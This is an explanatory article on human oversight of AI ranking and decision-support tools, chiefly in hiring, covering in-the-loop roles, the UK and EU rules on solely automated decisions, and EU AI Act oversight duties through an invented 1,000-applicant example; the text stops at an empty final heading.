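# Human oversight of AI decision support and automated rankings

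## Decision support, rankings and human oversight

A decision-support system scores, ranks or recommends, and a person formally makes the decision. Employers use such systems to sort job applicants, and hospitals use them to flag suspicious scans. Many produce an automated ranking, which orders people or cases by a computed score, often with a cut-off below which a case goes no further. Human oversight means the people, powers, information and procedures by which an organisation monitors and corrects its use of an AI system.

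The arrangement is also common outside hiring. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, gives examples in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Police in Durham, England, used a tool that graded suspects as a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending, but officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation. Polish job centres used a tool that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support, and advisers could override it.

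It is less clear than the definition suggests that the person in such an arrangement really decides. During 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, contacted 37 employers that it thought were using automated recruitment tools. Most of them believed their tools only supported decisions, but according to the ICO's *Introduction* to its findings, 16 of the 37 were probably using them to make decisions. This proportion may not hold for employers in general, because the ICO sought out likely users and the findings in its *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026) rest on voluntary conversations. The findings do suggest that an organisation can easily be wrong about whether it is using a tool to support decisions or to make them.

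### How a score becomes an outcome

In hiring, employers usually use AI tools before anyone at the company has met the applicant. The ICO's *Key findings* reports that they use them early in the process, mostly for roles with many applicants and for graduate or apprentice schemes, where a CV may not have much on it. One company in the ICO's examples gets around 10,000 applications a year for 100 roles.

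A hiring system takes in an applicant's CV, written answers, video interview transcript and behavioural game results. Some employers first ask yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK. A fixed rule rejects anyone who gives the wrong answer, without evaluating them. A model then evaluates the remaining applicants.

The model turns the data into a number, often a "fit" score, using weights set by the recruiter, such as how much adaptability or resourcefulness should count. "Fit" can mean different things in different tools. Some score skills, while others predict whether the candidate would succeed in the recruiter's own selection process, which involves predicting the recruiter's decisions as much as the applicant's performance.

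Next the software ranks the applicants by score, and somebody picks a cut-off. The ranking doesn't show how far apart the scores are, so the applicants in places 200 and 201 may have almost the same score or very different ones. The cut-off may well depend more on how many people the company can interview than on any natural line between good and bad applicants. The hiring manager then sees the result on a dashboard, perhaps in red, amber and green, and selects who goes through before invitations and rejections go out.

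The EDPS points out that a recommendation contains a series of intermediate steps and decisions, and that it frames the options the manager chooses among when she opens the dashboard. People made some of those earlier decisions when they picked the traits and set the weights, but they did so long before any particular applicant applied. For that reason, the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* does not accept work on the model's design as involvement in the decision about a person. The ICO also frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of people near the bottom of the list.

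### A thousand applications

A hypothetical company receives 1,000 applications, and its tool recommends advancing the top 200 and rejecting the other 800. A careful review of all 1,000 would find 100 suitable applicants, 80 of them in the top 200 and 20 among the other 800.

| | Suitable | Not suitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends advancing | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Tool recommends rejecting | 20 | 780 | 800 |
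| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The tool is useful because four in ten applicants above the cut-off are suitable, compared with one in forty below it and one in ten overall. It is wrong about 140 applicants, 120 unsuitable people it would advance and 20 suitable people it would reject, so 86% of its recommendations are right. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when most applicants are unsuitable, because a tool that rejected everybody would be right 90% of the time and would be useless.

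The two kinds of mistake also affect different people. An unsuitable applicant who advances takes up some of the company's time, but a later interview can correct the mistake. A suitable applicant among the 800 is rejected, and there is no later stage at which to correct the mistake.

Even if the manager reads the top 200 files with perfect care and judgement, she will find only 80 of the 100 suitable candidates. To find the other 20, somebody has to read the remaining 800 files, where 39 out of every 40 will confirm what the tool recommended. At five minutes a file (also an invented number), the top 200 take a little under 17 hours and the remaining 800 take nearly 67, which is presumably the work the company bought the tool to avoid.

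The figure of 100 in the example is artificial. A real employer has no definitive record of who is suitable, and two careful reviewers might disagree. The example uses a fixed figure to show what a given kind of review would catch and what it would miss.

### In, on and over the loop

An organisation can give a human overseer one of three roles. A person in the loop approves each decision. A person on the loop monitors the system as it runs and intervenes when something seems wrong, and a person over the loop sets the rules and checks aggregate results.

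Strictly, a human in the loop is an arrangement in which a person must act before a system's output takes effect, so if the person is absent, nothing happens. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare this arrangement to a gate, which lets nothing through until the person acts, and the alternatives to a switch, which lets the person divert a process that otherwise runs by itself. They point to an older scale of automation levels, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, on which "the computer acts if the human approves" and "the computer acts unless the human vetoes it in time" are adjacent, even though the default changes from inaction to action.

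At the invented company, if the 800 rejection emails wait for the manager's click, she is a gate. If they go out on Friday at noon unless she stops them, she is a switch, and they go out even if she hasn't looked at them. A head of recruitment who studies the pattern of rejections every quarter and moves the cut-off is over the loop. That may help next year's applicants, but it can't help anyone who already has the email. Baum and Laux group even a slow review of a whole batch with live monitoring, as long as the reviewer can still intervene before the results take effect.

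People use terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" inconsistently. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, count anyone able to intervene in an individual decision as in the loop, whether or not the process would run without them. An EU expert group's 2019 definition, reproduced in *Human Agency and Oversight*, requires the capability to intervene in every decision cycle, which the group concedes is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". The same EU vocabulary includes a "human in command", whom *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes as the ultimate authority over a system even when it runs autonomously. Baum and Laux classify both periodic review and advance rule-setting as "on the loop". A vendor's assurance that there is a human in the loop therefore does not establish whether the process would run without that person.

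*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how each position tends to fail. Approving every decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest option, and it turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. Monitoring preserves speed but relies on vigilance that people do not sustain. Checking aggregates works at any volume but detects harm to individuals late. The book recommends layering the three by stakes, with individual approval for decisions above a certain value or affecting vulnerable people. This is less helpful in hiring, because the stakes are much the same for all 800 people below the cut-off and can't be used to choose which files to open.

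Occupying one of these positions does not by itself make someone an overseer. Baum and Laux argue that a person who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judgement, is in the loop but is not an overseer. They reserve that term for someone whom the organisation has prepared and enabled to monitor the system and intervene. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between the task, which people carry out with the system's help, and the oversight of that task. They divide oversight into correcting single outputs in real time, watching the system's behaviour across many cases, and enforcing legal and contractual obligations.

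One person can both do a task and oversee it. For example, a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool can also override it and report that it keeps making the same error. Baum and Laux see a problem with this, because someone whose click keeps the process moving is part of the process she is supposed to oversee. Often nobody else can do it, and in those cases they would add a more independent overseer higher up, who looks at patterns or compliance. But when Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring case, they found a risk that, with two designated overseers, neither would take responsibility.

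### What the person is for

Institutions want a person in the process for several reasons, and different reasons can call for different arrangements. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop may play, some far less admirable than others.

The obvious reason for human oversight is to correct the system. A person may catch a factual error, counter a bias the system has learned from its data, or see that a sound general rule does not fit the case at hand. For example, a program's estimate of the risk of a medical treatment may depend on blood transfusions being available, but the doctor knows that this patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse one.

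Their cautionary example of correction comes from Michigan, where the state unemployment agency's MiDAS system accused benefit claimants of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a human reviewer had taken part. This was not a controlled experiment, so the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. If the comparison holds, human review greatly reduced the error rate but still left it unacceptably high for fraud investigations.

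Humans also fill roles that have little to do with accuracy. A person can give reasons, which someone affected by the decision may accept or contest. Some people think a person's presence protects dignity, because a machine's verdict on a serious matter reduces its subject to data, however accurate the verdict. A person may also be there to take over or shut things down when the system fails, to slow it down, or to help members of the public deal with it. Professions may want a person kept in the process to protect jobs, which Crootof and colleagues call the "warm body" role. Some people are there mainly as a sign that somebody has done something about the risks of automation, a role Crootof and colleagues suspect is very common.

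People also want human oversight so that someone is accountable for the result. Holding a person accountable is fair if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the decision. If not, she is what Elish and Hwang call a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for choices that other people made when they designed or bought the system.

The roles need different powers. A person who corrects errors must be able to change the result. To give honest reasons for the result, a person must understand how the system reached it, but doesn't necessarily need to be able to change it. A liability sponge only needs to be present. At the invented company, to catch the tool's worst mistakes, someone must read applications in the pile of 800 and be able to reverse a rejection. Concern for dignity might lead the company to give every rejected applicant a person to talk to, but all 20 suitable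 applicants could still be rejected.

The aims can also conflict. An organisation may keep a person in the process for the sake of dignity even though she makes the results less accurate, and Crootof and colleagues think that trade-off is at least debatable. They are more critical of keeping a person to protect jobs while claiming she is there to correct errors, because this hides the alternative of demanding a better algorithm. They think much of this rests on an assumption that people and machines will make up for each other's weaknesses. The EDPS shares this doubt and warns that merely including a person is unlikely to stop a system from producing wrongful outcomes.

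Michigan's 44% could mean that the reviewers barely looked, or that they looked properly but missed the error or lacked what they needed to see it. These problems have different remedies, so any organisation that has a person review a ranking has to ask whether the review is real and whether it is enough. A review is real if the reviewer considers the case and can change the outcome before it takes effect. UK data protection law uses a version of this test, which it calls meaningful human involvement. A real review may still not be enough, because even a conscientious reviewer may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output without checking it sufficiently. Or she may give her whole attention to the 200 applicants at the top and reject 20 suitable people whose files she never opened.

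## When a human reviewer counts in law

Under UK and EU data protection law, an organisation owes people extra protections when a machine, rather than a person, makes decisions about them, and sometimes it may not automate those decisions at all. Whether a manager's review of an automated ranking makes the decisions human depends on what she does with each application, because regulators and courts have mostly refused to count a signature alone.

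### The UK test

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data, and the UK kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after Brexit. The two had much the same rule on automated decisions until the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. The old article prohibited solely automated decisions with serious effects, with a few exceptions, whereas the new ones allow most such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, calls this a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

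Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A decision can therefore count as solely automated even if several people handled it. The rules apply only to significant decisions, which have a legal effect on someone or affect them to a similar degree. The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives online recruitment without meaningful human involvement as an example, so a rejection by the invented company's tool would qualify.

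The ICO also thinks a system makes a decision only if it evaluates something about a person. A shop's payment system that accepts some cards and refuses others just applies a rule that a human set. A lettings platform that uses someone's rental history and behaviour to judge whether they may rent an expensive property does make a decision. The yes-or-no question about the right to work probably resembles the payment cards. An applicant's rejection at the place 200 cut-off is much more like the lettings case because, although the cut-off looks like a fixed rule, her place depends on a score that the model produced by evaluating her.

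Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate or predict characteristics such as a person's reliability or performance at work. A fit score is a clear example. The Act doesn't set how much weight profiling should get, and heavy profiling doesn't by itself make a decision automated. The ICO is concerned that profiling is often complex, so a reviewer may find it hard to explain or challenge the result.

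It seems to follow that a manager who starts from a fit score must do more to make the decision her own than one who starts from a plain fact. In the ICO's example of sufficient involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. This is an easy case because the manager can find out whether the employee was late. A manager given a score of 71 for resourcefulness has nothing comparable to check it against.

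### What the ICO expects of the reviewer

According to the ICO's draft, a reviewer should assess the case while the outcome can still change, and should be able to influence it. She needs the discretion and authority to change the decision, and enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. She should also consider the data and factors behind the decision. The list isn't exhaustive, and the ICO expects her to meet it for every decision she makes about a person.

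A human review counts only if it happens before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while the reviewer can still change it. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's algorithm sets credit limits and a human looks at a case only if the customer challenges it. The ICO treats those decisions as automated. It also considers occasional spot checks insufficient, because the unchecked cases have no human involvement.

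A company can establish some of this once, by giving the manager authority, training her and holding back the emails until she has finished, but it can't establish in advance that she will actually assess each file. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) records that the ICO wanted monitoring to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, because their decisions may in effect be solely automated. The ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system's recommendation.

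Demonstrating an assessment is important because even a careful reviewer will usually agree with a good tool. In the example of 1,000 applications, a perfect reviewer would agree with 780 of the tool's 800 rejections, or 97.5%, while someone who never opened a file would agree with all 800. The agreement rate alone hardly distinguishes the two, so the company needs other evidence of what the reviewer did. In its current draft, the ICO tells organisations to record how the human took part.

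These criteria were apparently still not final in November 2026. The ICO published the draft on 31 March and closed its consultation on 29 May, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed "forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products" among its next steps. The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice, for which the ICO was collecting evidence about AI agents until 20 November, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026). For now, the draft is the best guide to how the regulator reads the Act, though the ICO may revise it and a court may read the Act differently.

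### When the review fails the test

If nobody was meaningfully involved in a significant decision, Article 22C requires four safeguards. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations about it, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Slaughter and May point out that a general privacy notice won't satisfy the information requirement under the ICO's draft, which calls for information about the actual outcome.

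Article 22B is stricter about special category data, such as data on health or ethnicity. An organisation may not use such data in a significant, solely automated decision unless one of two conditions holds. The first is that the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind the decision. The second is that the decision is necessary for a contract or has a basis in law, and there is a substantial public interest ground. If a hiring tool draws on information about disability, whether the process is lawful may therefore depend on the quality of the manager's review.

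Article 22D also lets ministers change the test without a new Act. With Parliament's approval, they can make regulations declaring whether a given type of case has meaningful human involvement.

The *Data Protection Act 2018* has parallel rules for the police, which cover only decisions with adverse effects. The police can omit the safeguards if applying them would, for example, prejudice an investigation, but they must reconsider the decision afterwards, as soon as reasonably practicable and with meaningful human involvement.

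The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. On that wording, it shouldn't matter whether anyone uses the opportunity. Parliament could have written the same test for employers, but it put two different tests side by side in one section, which makes it hard to argue that an employer's unused veto amounts to meaningful involvement.

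### The EU rule and scores that other people use

The EU still has the original Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978 that barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome.

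In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it protects an applicant even if she doesn't object. They also required human involvement to be more than "a token review". The Dutch regulator's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes their warning that an organisation can't avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement".

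The Court of Justice of the EU extended the rule in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a person, and a bank then refused that person a loan. The agency argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

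The court reasoned that treating only the bank as having made a decision would have left a gap in protection. The applicant would have had to ask the bank how the score came about, which the bank didn't know, while SCHUFA, which did know, would have had no duties under Article 22.

This matters for automated rankings because a supplier may score applicants for an employer that has never seen how the model works. If the employer rejects nearly everyone with a low score, the court's reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that the decision may have been made when the supplier calculated the score. It is unclear how far that reasoning applies to hiring. The company SCHUFA scored people on its own account, whereas many hiring suppliers process data on the employer's instructions. The employer would probably be responsible in those cases anyway. The court also didn't say how much reliance on a score counts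 as "strong". UK courts may take the judgment into account, but it doesn't bind them because it came after the UK had left the EU's legal system.

### Uber's reviewers

SCHUFA was about the influence of a score. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the role of human reviewers when it ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that employees in a specialist risk team had examined the software's signals before it deactivated any account, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

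The appeal court disagreed and found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber hadn't shown what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deactivating them. So a company that relies on a human reviewer should expect to have to prove what the reviewer contributed, not just that it has a review team.

The Dutch data protection regulator later fined Uber EUR 824,990,000 in a separate case. The legal basis included Article 22, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The regulator had investigated Uber's conduct between 2018 and 2022 after complaints from 171 French drivers, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber's systems could suspend drivers automatically for suspected fraud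 or low ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation.

*Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Uber has appealed. It describes deactivations "with no human review at all", so the fine shows more about the penalty for having no reviewer than about how good a reviewer has to be. The court's ruling is more useful to a company that does have a reviewer.

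Recruiters may soon get more guidance of this kind. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, has picked automated decision-making in recruitment as the subject of its 2027 joint enforcement action, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

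This is close to the ICO's draft, but California is more explicit that the reviewer must consider information beyond the system's output. A manager who studies the scores for an hour but never opens an application wouldn't qualify in California. In Britain, she might argue, though weakly, that she had considered the "factors" behind the decision.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 took a different approach, covering systems that are a "substantial factor" in decisions such as hiring. A system's output could be a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome, so a hiring tool would have been covered even if a human diligently reviewed its output. The legislature later postponed the Act's start from February to the end of June 2026 while debate over its content continued, so employers should check the text now in force before relying on the 2024 wording.

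Other states require much less. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* classifies a 2025 Virginia law as "simple human review". The law bars AI from making critical criminal justice decisions without some kind of human involvement, and very little involvement might be enough.

### Three reviewers and the same ranking

Suppose the invented company tries out three managers. Each has full authority over the 1,000 applications and works before any emails go out.

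The first manager reads every file, which takes about 83 hours at five minutes each. She should pass the UK, EU and California tests if she understands what the tool measures and where it goes wrong, and if she has real authority to change the outcome. If the company has only 200 interview slots and all are full, she can give one to the candidate ranked 640th only by removing someone else or getting another slot. A manager who may reorder the top 200 but not add anyone to it has no power over the rejections.

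The second manager reads only the top 200, so she is meaningfully involved in 200 decisions and has no involvement in the other 800. Each of those 800 people was rejected after being evaluated only by the tool. The company might reply that she made a single, careful decision to choose the best people from a pool of 1,000. But this misidentifies the decision, and the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that an organisation that does so can easily misjudge whether a human was involved at the right point.

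She could read a random sample of 50 from the 800, but under the ICO's draft the other 750 rejections would still be automated. The sample would also contain only one or two of the 20 suitable applicants. Sampling is worthwhile because she might learn something about the tool, but it would not help most of the people below the cut-off.

The third manager clicks "approve" 1,000 times, which takes about 83 minutes at five seconds a click. Nothing goes through without her approval, and she may well have the training and authority that the ICO wants. But she doesn't assess anything, so her decisions would almost certainly count as automated in the UK and the EU, and she would fail California's requirement to review and analyse. She would probably pass the test for the intelligence services, because she could have said no each time.

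Colorado's 2024 wording would have treated the three companies alike, because at each the ranking assists in the decision and can alter the outcome.

### Should the test be lighter or stricter?

The company doesn't have to pass the test. UK law lets it automate the 800 rejections openly if it uses no special category data, has a lawful basis for processing and provides the safeguards. The ICO lists advantages of doing so, including faster, more consistent decisions based on criteria the organisation can audit and improve. On this view, a demanding test for human involvement does little harm, because an organisation that can't meet it has a lawful alternative. A lighter test would spare careful organisations some paperwork, but it would also let the third manager's employer avoid the safeguards.

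Applicants are clearly better off with open automation than with the third manager. She finds none of the 20 suitable people, and if the company wrongly treats her clicks as human decisions, it won't offer anyone the right to contest them. If the company instead automates openly and one in ten of the 800 asks for a human to look again, reading those 80 files takes less than seven hours.

The weakness is that suitable applicants who were rejected have to ask for a review. If they ask no more often than the others, those 80 files will contain about two of the 20. The company would recover half of the 20 only if half of them challenged their rejection, and most rejected applicants probably just apply somewhere else. The safeguards cost the company little partly because few people use them. They give individuals a remedy, but they can't be expected to catch most of the tool's mistakes.

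The second manager reads the top 200 files and turns down the 120 people who aren't suitable. Oddly, those 120 have no right under Article 22C to contest the outcome, because she was meaningfully involved. The 800 people whose files she never opened do have that right. In effect, the law treats her reading as the safeguard, although she may have relied heavily on the score.

Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that public law can partly fill this gap. Under the *Tameside* case of 1976, a public authority must take reasonable steps to get the information it needs for a decision. Huq thinks that an official who relies substantially on an AI recommendation should therefore look into both the facts of the case and whether the system is suitable and reliable. But the courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made.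 The duty applies only to public bodies, so it might help someone who has lost a benefit but not someone rejected by a private employer.

The definition matters more than the official figures suggest. In 2024, 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised data, and 10% of large ones, reported using automated decision-making, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). The ICO notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" instead, and infers that many of these systems retain some human involvement. Its findings about employers are a reason to question that label.

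In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), published with its report of 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement or intervention. The committee asked for clearer law on the safeguards and for stronger protection in the UK GDPR against the misuse of automated decisions.

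The first half of that conclusion adds little to the ICO's draft, but the committee's reasoning goes further, at least as Crick (2026) summarises it in *Human rights in the loop*. A reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

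The first manager, who reads all 1,000 files but sees each applicant's rank before she starts, would find this kind of independence harder to show. She would probably satisfy the ICO's draft. To satisfy the committee, the company might have to show that she would have reached the same view without the rank, and proof that she read the file wouldn't be enough. The committee's report is a recommendation and hasn't changed the law. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

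## Legal duties that a human reviewer does not remove

Because the manager reads all 1,000 applications, the invented company's hiring decisions should fall outside the data protection rules on solely automated decisions. If the company hires in the EU, however, the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, still applies to its ranking tool. The Act allows high-risk systems only if the organisations that supply and use them meet a long list of requirements, including human oversight.

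The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops or commissions an AI system and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Here the vendor of the ranking tool is the provider and the invented company is the deployer. An employer that builds its own tool is both.

### Why the tool stays high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, where the listed uses include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the classification depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system. A reviewer doesn't change that purpose, so human involvement "has no effect on the classification". The Act requires oversight because a system is high-risk, so a provider can hardly cite that oversight as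 proof that the system isn't high-risk.

Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they don't materially influence decisions. The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out four conditions, any one of which can be enough. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of completed human work, or do preparatory work for an assessment. It may also detect patterns in past decisions, as long as it doesn't replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. Human involvement can help show which of these tasks a system performs, but under the draft guidelines a provider can't qualify for the exemption just by adding a reviewer.

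Under the draft, the conditions are narrow. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for counts as a procedural task, but scoring or ranking them does not. Preparatory work includes giving an official the relevant legal provisions, but not recommending an outcome in the case. A system used after a manager has finished an assessment may qualify if it refines that assessment, but not if it proposes a substantially different answer. The company therefore couldn't rely on this last condition if its manager read every file first and then used the tool for a second opinion.

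Article 6(3) never exempts an Annex III system that profiles people. The definition of profiling comes from the GDPR, and a fit score that predicts someone's performance at work meets that definition. A ranking tool that produces such a score would therefore be high-risk even if it met one of the four conditions. This rule is in the Act itself, so it doesn't depend on what happens to the draft guidelines.

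The same rule can apply to tools that check the reviewers. In one of the draft's examples, a system loses the exemption because it profiles recruiters, evaluating their personal characteristics as it looks for departures from past hiring patterns. By contrast, the European Commission's *Employment* examples exempt a system that audits completed hiring decisions using anonymised data. Software that an employer uses to identify which managers rubber-stamp decisions is therefore likely to be high-risk too.

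The example closest to the invented company is a job-matching tool that produces scores, fit categories and a "top 5" list. Recruiters may review, override or supplement its recommendations, but the Commission still considers it high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to the decision. In another example, a background-check tool labels applicants as low, medium or high risk, and employers may exclude the high-risk ones before anyone reads their files. The process formally includes human review, but the review comes too late for the excluded applicants, who are in much the same position as the 800 below the cut-off.

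The exempt hiring tools do much simpler tasks, such as checking a lawyer's bar membership against an official register, scheduling interviews or acknowledging applications. The Commission also exempts a system that organises CVs into a searchable database, but probably would not if the database sorted its search results by suitability. A vendor cannot gain an exemption by splitting a ranking tool into modules that each look harmless. Under the draft, the modules count as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone.

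A provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

The Act required the guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the European Commission did not publish a draft until 19 May. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the final text won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The firm still expects national authorities to follow the guidelines.

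### What the overseer must be able to do

Human oversight under Article 14 aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The table's first column paraphrases the article, and the other two suggest what it might mean for a hiring tool.

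| The overseer must be able to | The provider could build | The deployer could organise |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | A list of the jobs and applicants it tested the tool on, and a view of scores across all applicants | Training on those limits, and time to study patterns as well as files |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A warning beside the score | Training that uses the tool's past mistakes |
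| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what a score of 71 predicts, and how reliably | Practice in reading scores alongside applications |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | A control that moves any applicant across the cut-off | Authority to add someone when the interview slots are full |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | A stop button that also holds back unsent rejections | A named person who may press it, and a plan for working without the tool |

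The second ability, staying aware of over-reliance, is the least demanding. A manager can know that people over-rely on scores and still do so herself. Article 14 requires the provider to help her stay aware of this tendency, but it doesn't set a standard for how well she resists it.

The fourth requirement is that she be able to override the output "in any particular situation", so the dashboard must also let her open and promote applicants below the cut-off. The fifth needs some interpretation in hiring, where nothing physical has to stop. Stopping the scoring at eleven on Friday would achieve little if the rejection emails still went out at noon.

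All five are abilities, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to use them on every application. It does require case-by-case checks for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example from camera footage. Two competent people must separately confirm each match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and borders. The lawmakers set no similar requirement for recruitment.

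The second manager, who reads only the top 200 files, might therefore satisfy Article 14 if she could open and reverse any of the other 800 decisions and had the training and tools to know when to do so. Those 800 decisions could still be solely automated under the GDPR, because she never considered them. The first manager reads every file carefully, which satisfies the GDPR test but doesn't show that the vendor has given her a way to stop the tool.

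### What the employer must organise

The May 2026 text of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deploying company to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as "the necessary support". A well-trained manager with full authority probably lacks that support if they have one afternoon to do 83 hours of reading.

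The company must also make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. It may choose how to organise its own staff and resources to carry out the provider's oversight measures.

The Act's general duty on AI literacy is weaker than the Article 26 requirement that overseers be competent. Since the July amendment, providers and deployers have had to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An employer that relied on a general awareness course for its overseers would still have to show that they had the competence that article requires.

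The company must monitor the system too. If it has reason to think that the tool may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay, and suspend use of the tool. Suppose the manager notices that nearly everyone with a career break falls below the cut-off. She can put forward the suitable candidates she finds among them, and a good reviewer would. But if the pattern amounts to such a risk, the company breaches its duty by continuing to use the tool while she corrects individual cases.

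Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk Annex III system makes or assists in making decisions about them. Because the duty covers assistance, the company must tell all 1,000 applicants, including those whose files a manager read carefully. The UK's data protection safeguards, by contrast, no longer apply once a human is meaningfully involved. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at the workplace, and all deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation.

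Certain deployers, including public bodies, must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a draft template for this assessment until 15 January 2027.

### Requirements that the reviewer cannot meet

Article 14 is one of several requirements in its part of the Act, and a provider must meet them all, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* sets out. It must run a risk management process throughout the system's life. It must use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and examine them for bias. It must write technical documentation before it sells the system, design the system to keep logs, and give deployers usable instructions. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its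 purpose.

The reviewer can't do much about any of these. The invented company's tool is wrong about 140 of its 1,000 applicants. If the first manager corrects all 140 mistakes, the company makes better decisions, but the tool is no more accurate. The vendor may be selling it to fifty other employers whose managers correct nothing.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, human oversight is meant to reduce risks, particularly those that persist "despite" the Act's other requirements. A vendor could argue with some basis that accuracy only has to be appropriate, and that a tool can be less accurate if experts check all its output than if it acts alone, since the Act makes oversight proportionate to risk and context. But a vendor that skips its bias checks because a recruiter will look at the results is using oversight to replace the other requirements.

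The Act also prohibits some AI systems even with human oversight, including most that infer people's emotions in the workplace. The European Commission says in its draft guidelines that a prohibited employment system is unlawful whatever safeguards the provider or deployer adds. If a video interview tool falls under the ban, an employer can't make it lawful by having a recruiter watch the recordings.

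### When the duties apply

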